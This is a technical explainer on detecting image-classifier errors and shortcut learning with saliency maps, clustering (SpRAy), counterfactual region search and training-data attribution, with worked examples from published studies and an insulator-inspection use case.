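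Like the faithfulness metric, these tests show what the classifier depends on, not whether the prediction is right. Once a person has judged the label, a developer needs to know what the classifier depends on.

### Where the masking test misleads

Removing part of a photograph means replacing it with something else, and the replacement can itself change the prediction. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* by blacking out 16 by 16 pixel patches of ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50's predictions changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least relevant patches first. With a quarter of the image black, most predictions had little to do with the picture, and the model increasingly predicted classes such as maze and crossword puzzle, which resemble the pattern of black squares.

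They then used masking to compare four sets of explanations for the ResNet-50: its own, those of a copy trained from a different random start, those of a vision transformer, and random ones. Hiding the top regions changed the predictions at about the same rate for all four. For a network like this, a changed prediction is therefore weak evidence that the map was right.

In insulator images, a black patch in the middle of a shell may look like a scar or a missing piece, so masking could create evidence for the fault that the reviewer is trying to test. The classifiers were trained on images with black padding, but that padding was around the shell.

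Sarpong and Commey call this kind of problem an off-manifold failure, in which the method makes the model extrapolate to inputs unlike real ones. There are several ways to reduce it:

- **Hide a control region.** The software also hides an unhighlighted region of the same size and shape. Only the difference between the two drops counts as evidence about the map.
- **Try several fills.** If black, grey and a blurred copy of the region give different answers, the test is inconclusive. With eight fill colours, Jain and colleagues found that LIME explanations of the ResNet-50 agreed little more than random ones.
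- **Drop the patches from a vision transformer.** The software can leave out some of the patch tokens without replacing them. In the same study, a small transformer usually kept its original prediction even after losing large parts of the image.
- **Train the classifier on masked images.** Retraining with half the patches removed at random made the ResNet-50 much more stable. But the test then describes the retrained classifier, so it helps only if that is the one in service.
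- **Edit the image realistically.** An editor could paint over an ID tag with the surrounding glaze, which leaves an ordinary-looking shell.

In *Explaining Failure*, Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues give an example of realistic editing. A network had misclassified a photograph of a Gila monster, a large lizard, on a reddish surface. One feature was much weaker than usual for the class, and in the training pictures it responded to pale ground around the animal. The researchers changed the red surface to white in a photo editor, and the network then classified the picture correctly. The animal was unchanged, so the edit shows that the network depended on the ground.

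### Adding the image content to the map

An ID tag and a flashover scar in the same place can produce nearly identical saliency maps, although anyone looking at the photograph could tell the tag from the scar. A second model could also tell them apart if it received the highlighted part of the image along with the map.

Tersol Montserrat, Loftus and Daihes (2023), in *A Saliency-based Clustering Framework for Identifying Aberrant Predictions*, built such a system for a classifier that finds limb fractures in animal radiographs. They define an aberrant prediction as "a significantly illogical or unjustifiable prediction". In their notation, a prediction is aberrant if

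d(C_y, C_x) > λ

where C_x stands for the features the classifier used, C_y for the true features of the class, d for a measure of how different they are, and λ for a threshold. Under this definition, a correct fracture call is aberrant if it rests on a side marker printed on the film. A wrong call is not aberrant if it points to a part of the bone that a vet would also want to check.

The system works in four steps:

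1. Grad-CAM computes a map for the classifier's prediction.
2. The software crops the radiograph to the highlighted region and joins the crop to the map as an extra image channel.
3. An encoder, a ConvNeXt network, turns the joined image into an embedding.
4. A nearest-neighbour method assigns the embedding to one of six clusters.

The researchers chose six clusters partly from numerical scores and partly by looking for visual features they wanted the model to separate, such as vertical lines, horizontal lines, medical devices and zoomed-out views. The dataset contained 3,970 images, a fifth of them for testing.

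To find aberrant predictions, they first measured how well each crop matched the fracture that veterinary experts had marked. A crop can miss the fracture and still show a reasonable place to look, so radiologists inspected samples of the poorly matching crops. They judged 81% aberrant in the cluster that held most of the zoomed-out crops, 25% in a cluster of crops without clear lines, and less than 5% in the others. These percentages may apply only to the poorly matching crops, not to whole clusters.

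The researchers recommend excluding the two clusters with the most aberrant predictions. The original classifier had a precision of 76.8% on fractures, compared with 91.8% to 100% in the four clusters they kept. The "20%" improvement they report is relative, since the rise from 76.8% to 91.8% is 15 percentage points.

This system excludes doubtful predictions instead of sending them to a person, so any real fracture in an excluded cluster is lost. Tersol Montserrat and colleagues report that recall fell by 7.2%, with aberrant predictions left out of the calculation. The size of the loss is uncertain because the paper gives two conflicting precision figures for the cluster that lacks clear lines. The text gives 91.5%, so excluding the cluster would discard mostly correct predictions. A figure caption gives 0%, with no true positives in either excluded cluster, in which case excluding them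 should not have lowered recall.

The clusters also depend on supervision, because the researchers used a small labelled dataset to train the embeddings to identify aberrant predictions. Someone has to redo the clustering by hand whenever the classifier is retrained. The insulator detector needs only true class labels, which a developer already has. SignalPET, the company whose production classifier the researchers tested, supported the study, owns the data and employed two of the three authors. The researchers did not compare the system with dropping the least confident fracture calls, which should also raise precision and lower recall.

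### A roof window that looked like a car

Feature profiles can also show what kind of object the classifier identified. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said and colleagues, 2026) applies PCX to drone images of floods. PCX compares a prediction's features with those of typical training examples. The model, a version of the object detector YOLO, draws boxes around cars. Its training examples fell into four groups: white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and a mixture of blurry cars.

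In one validation image, the model mistook a window on a roof for a white car. The researchers described the most relevant feature as "white vehicle side windows", based on the training images that activate it most. The model used this feature much more than it did for the nearest typical car, and PCX labelled the prediction an outlier.

A position map would probably have been less informative here, because it would have highlighted the window, where the model had drawn its box, and shown a compact object like any other car. The feature profile gives a reviewer a specific explanation to check against the photograph. It might also help with a stain that resembles flashover, if the classifier uses some features of flashover more or less for stains than for real damage.

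Heydari and colleagues give only this one example and do not report how many of the detector's errors PCX would flag. They could have counted these on the same validation images, since the detector made many errors there, with an F1 of 0.57 on cars.

### Finding the region behind a wrong prediction

After a reviewer corrects a label, a developer may want to know which part of the image caused the error. An ordinary saliency map often doesn't help. Hartley and colleagues describe a picture of goldfish that VGG16 classified as a roundworm. Grad-CAM and several other methods all highlighted the fish, which is also the region that should support a correct prediction.

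They looked instead for features that activated more strongly than in 99.9% of the true class's training images. In the goldfish picture, one fish strongly activated a feature that normally responds to wheels. Hiding that fish changed the prediction to goldfish.

They then repeated this for every image that VGG16 had misclassified in the ImageNet validation set. The software divided each image into patches and hid those that most activated the most surprising feature. This corrected 5,116 predictions, about 36% of the errors, compared with 32% when it used plain gradients to choose the patches. But an image counted as corrected if any of 44 combinations of patch size and number of hidden patches worked. The best single combination corrected 1,459 images, or about 10%, compared with 1,180 with plain gradients. The researchers did not test random patches, so hiding any patches might have corrected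 some of these images.

Many errors have no distracting region to remove. For 87% of VGG16's misclassified images, the features of the true class were weaker on average than in training, compared with 46% of correctly classified images. This measure closely tracks the true class's score (rank correlation 0.998), so low values are expected for errors, but the result still suggests that missing evidence is a common cause. For example, if glare hides the damage on a shell, covering the glare will not reveal the damage.

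#### Searching for a region that restores the right answer

Newer methods search over combinations of regions. LIMA, from *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025), usually divides an image into 49 patches of similar pixels. It adds one patch at a time, choosing the one that most improves an objective. This objective depends mainly on how strongly the visible patches support the true class and how much support for that class falls when they are removed. For a misclassified image, the search looks for a small region that the classifier labels correctly when the rest of the image is hidden. The patches added after that point bring the wrong answer back.

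The researchers measured the highest score the true class reached with at most 25% of the image visible. On 400 misclassified bird photographs, with an EfficientNetV2-M classifier, the average was 0.41 for a version of LIMA that uses larger, object-like regions. It was 0.30 for RISE, which scores regions by averaging over random masks, and 0.23 for Grad-CAM++. The comparison favours LIMA because its search directly raises almost the same quantity that the test measures. This test also hides most of the image, so its result could have the same bias as the masking test.

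Chen and colleagues describe the regions as counterfactual evidence, not formally identified causes. The search shows that a different view of the image would have led to the right answer, and there may be several such views.

LIMA needs the true label to explain errors in this way, so it can't be used to decide which images to flag. It can be used after a review, when the label is available, and it runs fairly quickly. On a ResNet-101, LIMA ran the classifier up to 1,660 times and took about 5 seconds per image on a fast graphics card. At that speed, 180 flagged shells would take about 15 minutes.

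PhaseWin speeds up this kind of search. An ordinary greedy search rescores all the remaining patches after every choice, so doubling the number of patches roughly quadruples the work. PhaseWin scores them all once per phase, drops those that contribute much less than the best one, and compares only a small group of the rest in detail. With fixed settings, its work grows in proportion to the number of patches, and Gu and colleagues report only a small loss in quality.

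The search can also target the model's own wrong prediction, which requires no true label. If the model classified a healthy shell as flashover, this search would look for the patches that most support "flashover", such as a reflection, while a search targeting "healthy" would look for the patches that should have led to the correct class. A developer could compare the two results to see whether the classifier missed the evidence for the right class or gave too much weight to something else.

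#### Tracing the error to training images

A map that highlights the right region may still not explain the error. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) traces the answers of a visual question-answering model to the training examples that influenced them. In the paper's example of a wrong answer, the model attended to relevant parts of the image but relied on the wrong concept, as VGG16 did with the goldfish.

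*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) traces an error to particular regions of the training images. The method scores each training image by whether one more training step on it would help or hurt the correct prediction for the misclassified picture, then locates the regions responsible in the most harmful images. When a network classified a sheep as a dog, the most harmful images were one of a dalmatian that looks rather like the sheep and one of a dog and a sheep together, where the influence came from the dog. A developer could check the second picture's label or crop it to one animal. The dalmatian image is a good picture of a dog, so the better remedy there would probably be to add more pictures of similar sheep.

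## Finding shortcuts too common to look unusual

The method's main weakness is that it misses shortcuts the classifier uses often. The insulator detector exposed the classifier's reliance on printed ID tags because the classifier rarely relied on them. If it had relied on ID tags for most flashover shells, maps highlighting a tag would have been normal, and the detector would not have flagged them.

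### A class that rests on a watermark

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 100 photographs as horses, relying on a watermark in the corner for 90 of them and on the horse for the other 10. Suppose also that the encoder places every watermark map at 0 on a line and every horse map at 1. Deep SAD sets its centre at their average, 0.1.

| What the classifier relied on | Predictions | Position | Distance from centre |
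|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 90 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Horse | 10 | 1 | 0.9 |

Any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 flags the 10 sound predictions and passes the 90 that rely on the watermark. Training the encoder further doesn't solve the problem, because the loss pulls the maps of all correct predictions towards the centre. At best, the horse maps end up close to the watermark maps and the detector passes all 100 predictions.

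The detector also misses errors that the shortcut causes. If the classifier calls a watermarked car a horse, the saliency map highlights the watermark, so the encoder places it 0.1 from the centre and the detector accepts it. Labelling such errors as anomalies for training would hardly help, because their maps look like the 90 maps that the loss pulls towards the centre, and the encoder can't place the same map both near the centre and far from it.

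As with the stars and moons, accuracy on an ordinary test set does not reveal the shortcut. PCX has several prototypes per class, so it would treat the horse maps as a second usual pattern, but it would also treat the watermark maps as usual. Someone has to look at the usual maps and decide whether the evidence in them is acceptable.

### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Lapuschkin and colleagues used Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to group similar maps for inspection. The similarity formula and matrix below follow the description in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026).

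1. **Compute the maps.** The software computes a map for every image of one class, using layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. **Shrink them.** It reduces all the maps to the same small size, which speeds up the comparison and makes it statistically easier.
3. **Build a similarity graph.** Each map becomes a point, and a line between maps hᵢ and hⱼ has the weight sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²). The weight is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for very different ones, and σ controls how quickly it falls. The software can drop the lines between maps that are not near neighbours.
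4. **Read the number of clusters from the eigenvalues.** If S is the table of weights and D is a diagonal matrix holding the sum of each row, the software computes the eigenvalues of L = I − D⁻¹S. Each well-separated group contributes one eigenvalue near zero. A large jump to the next eigenvalue, called an eigengap, shows where the groups end.
5. **Inspect each cluster.** The eigenvectors that belong to the smallest eigenvalues give every map a few coordinates, and a standard clustering algorithm groups the maps by them. A person then looks at examples from each cluster.

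In the watermark example, suppose two maps have a similarity of 1 if the classifier relied on the same thing in both, and 0.01 if it did not. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0.08, and 1 repeated 98 times. The jump comes after the second eigenvalue, so there are two clusters. The 90 watermark maps form one cluster, which is judged like any other, whereas Deep SAD uses those maps as the standard for judging the rest.

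### Horses, aeroplanes and boats

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. The classifier that recognised horses by a source tag was a Fisher vector model, an older design that feeds statistics of local image patterns into a linear classifier. Its horse maps fell into four clusters:

- the horse and its rider
- a source tag on a portrait-format photograph
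- hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
- a source tag on a landscape-format photograph

About a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag. When the researchers removed it from one photograph, the model no longer recognised the horse, and when they added it to a picture of a sports car, the model called the car a horse. The ordinary test score did not reveal this problem. The model's average precision on horses (a measure of how well it ranks horse pictures above others) was 80.5%, close to the 81.6% of a deep network that relied on the horse and rider.

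SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the deep network. The researchers had made the photographs square by repeating the border pixels, which for aeroplanes mostly produced plain blue strips. One of the network's strategies for recognising aeroplanes was to use these strips. The researchers had missed this when they checked the heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. Insulator images have black padding whose width depends on the shape of the crop, so a developer should check them for the same problem.

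The boat class most resembles the watermark example. The Fisher vector model recognised almost every boat in the collection by the water at the bottom of the picture. The boats themselves sometimes counted as evidence against the class because they hid the water. Clustering has little to separate in such a class, so a developer should inspect the largest cluster first. Inspecting only the small or odd clusters would miss the shortcut.

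If someone has drawn boxes around the objects, a simple ratio also helps:

μ = (average positive relevance per pixel outside the boxes) / (average positive relevance per pixel inside them)

A high ratio means the classifier recognizes that class mainly by its surroundings. The insulator dataset has bounding boxes around whole shells, so someone would have to mark the damage before using the ratio there.

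### Whether clustering works only on training images

Floreale and colleagues rule out SpRAy for maintenance because they say it can process only explanations of training images, but none of the five steps requires training images. SpRAy needs a classifier, a set of images and a class to explain, so an inspection team could run it on last month's drone photographs without true labels.

The objection is right in a narrower sense, because SpRAy groups a batch of maps rather than scoring each image as it arrives. A developer could add such scoring by assigning each new map to the nearest cluster and flagging the image if an expert has marked that cluster as a shortcut. Floreale and colleagues point out that SpRAy needs an expert to interpret the clusters, whereas their detector trains on class labels alone. But that expert can discover that the classifier relies on a tag for most images in a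 class. The insulator detector can't reveal this because it sends only unusual maps to a person.

### Early tests on hidden faults

Clustering can reveal a shortcut only if it leaves a trace in the saliency maps. Two 2022 studies tested whether explanations contain such traces, with mostly discouraging results.

*Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) compared 12 normal ResNet-50 networks, which differed only in their random starts, with 24 altered ones. The score for each image was the average distance between the altered network's map and the normal maps, divided by the average distance among the normal maps. An explanation method detected an altered network if that network's average score over 50 images was higher than every normal network's.

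Four of the altered networks were trained on photographs, of which 10%, 30%, 50% or all had the class number printed in the bottom right corner. The table compares Grad-CAM with integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one.

| Alteration | Detected with Grad-CAM | Detected with integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy noise on the training images | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
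| Backdoor | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Class number in the corner | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| One class missing from training | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Blurred faces in training | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

The 50 images were ordinary photographs without a printed number, so the maps had no number to highlight in the corner. In a second test, the researchers mixed 40 ordinary photographs with 40 that had a number and checked whether the score separated the two groups. With Grad-CAM, the AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.55, compared with 0.95 or more for backdoor triggers. With integrated gradients, it was 0.77 to 0.85 on three of the networks but 0.42 on the one trained only on images with a number.

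Denain and Steinhardt deliberately made these tests easy. They had a dozen normal networks for comparison, which a developer with one classifier lacks. A person might still notice a bright corner that the paper's automatic distance measure underrates, but the result is a bad sign for any detector that relies on Grad-CAM maps alone.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted artefacts in the training data, confirmed that the networks used them as shortcuts, and tested the explanations as if the user did not know what the artefact was. Attribution maps, concept-based explanations and rankings of training images were all ineffective, especially when the artefact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also sometimes pointed to a shortcut in networks that did not use it, so a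 suspicious cluster needs to be checked on edited images before anyone acts on it.

In reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a common measure for comparing how well all types of explanation detect unknown shortcuts, and argued that some may be effective. The gap between Grad-CAM and integrated gradients on the printed numbers also suggests that the choice of method matters.

### The 2026 reproducibility study

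Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy itself under difficult conditions. They trained ResNet-18 networks on five image sets, each with a known shortcut. Four had only 1,000 images for training and validation, and each of these came in two versions. In one version, the shortcut agreed with the label in 98% of the images, leaving 10 exceptions in each class. In the other, only one class had so few exceptions.

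The networks learned the shortcuts thoroughly. One had to distinguish dark squares from bright ones in images where the background's brightness also predicted the label. It classified 97.5% of the validation images correctly, but only 51.1% of the images in a test set where the background no longer predicted the label.

The researchers then used SpRAy to sort the images in each of the two classes by the shortcut feature, for example into faces with a faint watermark and faces with a bold one. This gave four groups. The table shows the share of images in each group that belonged there, for the version of each set on which SpRAy did better.

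| Task | Shortcut | Correctly grouped, worst to best group |
|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Brightness of the background | 98% to 100% |
| Healthy or cancerous tissue | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment | 65% to 100% |
| Early or growing ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle | 63% to 97% |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 20% to 99% |
| Blond or not | Gender | No usable groups |

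In the worst case, SpRAy put 30 unsmiling faces in the bold-watermark group, and only 6 of them had a bold watermark.

These figures also took a lot of manual work. Standard clustering algorithms almost never produced usable groups, so the researchers plotted the maps in two dimensions and drew the clusters by hand, after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who did not already know about the shortcut could have found the same clusters.

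Sometimes SpRAy grouped the images by a different feature. It separated tissue images with a black bar across them from the rest, and it sorted the blond and non-blond faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender count these groupings as failures because they were looking for other features, but they could be useful to a developer, since the networks may have used the bar and the background as shortcuts too.

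The test was harder than the horse example because exceptions made up as little as 2% of a class, and because the watermark appeared on every face and varied only in opacity, whereas the source tag was either present or absent. SpRAy is therefore most promising for simple, distinct shortcuts with a fair number of exceptions. When a shortcut covers nearly the whole class, inspecting the typical maps is probably more useful than searching for a second cluster.

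### Shortcuts that cover the object

A saliency map shows which parts of an image the classifier used, so it can separate a watermark from a horse elsewhere in the image. It can't show whether the classifier used an object or only the object's colour or texture, because these are in the same place.

Suppose one feature map responds to the shape of a flashover scar and another to a brown tint in the glaze. On one shell, both feature maps have the values [[0, 4], [0, 0]]. One classifier gives the shape a weight of 1 and the tint a weight of 0, and a second classifier does the reverse. Both classifiers produce the saliency map [[0, 4], [0, 0]], so neither a person nor a detector could tell from the map that only the first has learned to recognise damage.

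The ovarian follicles are a real example of this problem. Early and growing follicles should be told apart by the layers of cells around them, but growing follicles also tend to be larger. A saliency map that covers the follicle could fit either criterion. The tissue images have the same problem because the colour cast covers the whole picture. The network trained on them classified 99% of the validation images correctly, but only 55% of a balanced test set.

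Relevances per feature, as in PCX, keep the information that the map discards. In the scar example, they are (1, 0) for the first classifier and (0, 1) for the second. Delzer and Bender therefore ran SpRAy on relevances from inside the network, where shape and colour are more likely to activate different features. A layer near the middle worked best for background brightness, and layers close to the output usually worked best for the other shortcuts.

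A developer can also test a suspected feature by editing images. Shifting the colours of a tissue image or enlarging a small follicle leaves the true class unchanged, so a changed prediction suggests that the classifier relies on colour or size.

### Shortcuts visible only in the training images

A shortcut can also cause an error in an image that does not contain it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* added a red square to training pictures of sheep but not cows. The network learned to recognise sheep by the square and often classified sheep without one as cows. The Grad-CAM map of such an error mostly highlighted the sheep, since there was no square to highlight. An explanation detector would probably not flag the image, because a correct "cow" prediction should also produce a map centred on an animal.

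Training feature attribution can find the cause of an error by tracing it to regions of the training images. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the pixel maps highlighted the square.

The researchers also varied how common the shortcut was by putting a coloured patch on between 0% and 100% of the dog pictures in a small training set of dogs, ships and cars. As the share rose, the network misclassified more ships with the patch as dogs, and more of the influential pixels in the training images lay inside the patch. The method therefore gives a clearer signal as a shortcut becomes more common, whereas an anomaly detector gives a weaker one. However, the method needs a known error to start from, and a tint that covers the object would probably be as hard to recognise in a training image as in a new one.

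### Cleaning the training set before training the detector

If a developer finds that 90 of 100 correct predictions rest on a watermark, the classifier itself needs correcting. Marking the saliency maps for those predictions as anomalies and leaving the classifier alone would make the detector send about 90% of the class to the operator, who would find nearly all the predicted labels correct.

Delzer and Bender compared several ways to do this, four of which are in the table below. DFR retrains only the last layer, on a set with equal numbers from each group. Group DRO gives more weight in training to the groups with the highest loss. RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to the shortcut. CFKD alters images until the prediction changes, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed too. If it has not, CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with its original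 label.

The figures are the average accuracy over the four groups on new images, in percent. The first three methods received the true group labels.

| Shortcut | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background brightness | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Watermark opacity | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Hospital colour cast | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
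| Follicle size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD did best overall and needs no group labels, but its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which a developer with this problem would not have. People would have to judge the altered images instead, about 4,000 for a set of 1,000 images. DFR was at a disadvantage because for most sets it had only 32 images to retrain on, and the network had already learned them.

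Errors in the groups can cancel the benefit. With groups from SpRAy instead of the true ones, RR-ClArC reached only 68.8% on the follicles, less than the uncorrected network. If the shortcut is a tag or a watermark, painting over it in every training image may be simpler and needs no groups.

Any of these corrections changes the classifier and therefore its maps, so a detector trained beforehand would need retraining. The practical order is:

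1. **Cluster the maps of the training images.** The developer does this for each predicted class, using relevances per feature as well as maps of places.
2. **Inspect every cluster, starting with the largest.** An expert looks at the photographs beside the maps.
3. **Test each suspected shortcut.** The developer removes it from some images and adds it to images of another class, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse and the car.
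4. **Clean the images and retrain the classifier.** The developer then measures its accuracy on images in which the shortcut and the label disagree. This may require collecting new ones, since Delzer and Bender had only two such images per group for validation in most sets and found them too few to choose reliably between versions of a model.
5. **Compute new maps and train the explanation detector on them.** Clustering the maps of later images from time to time can reveal shortcuts that the first round missed.
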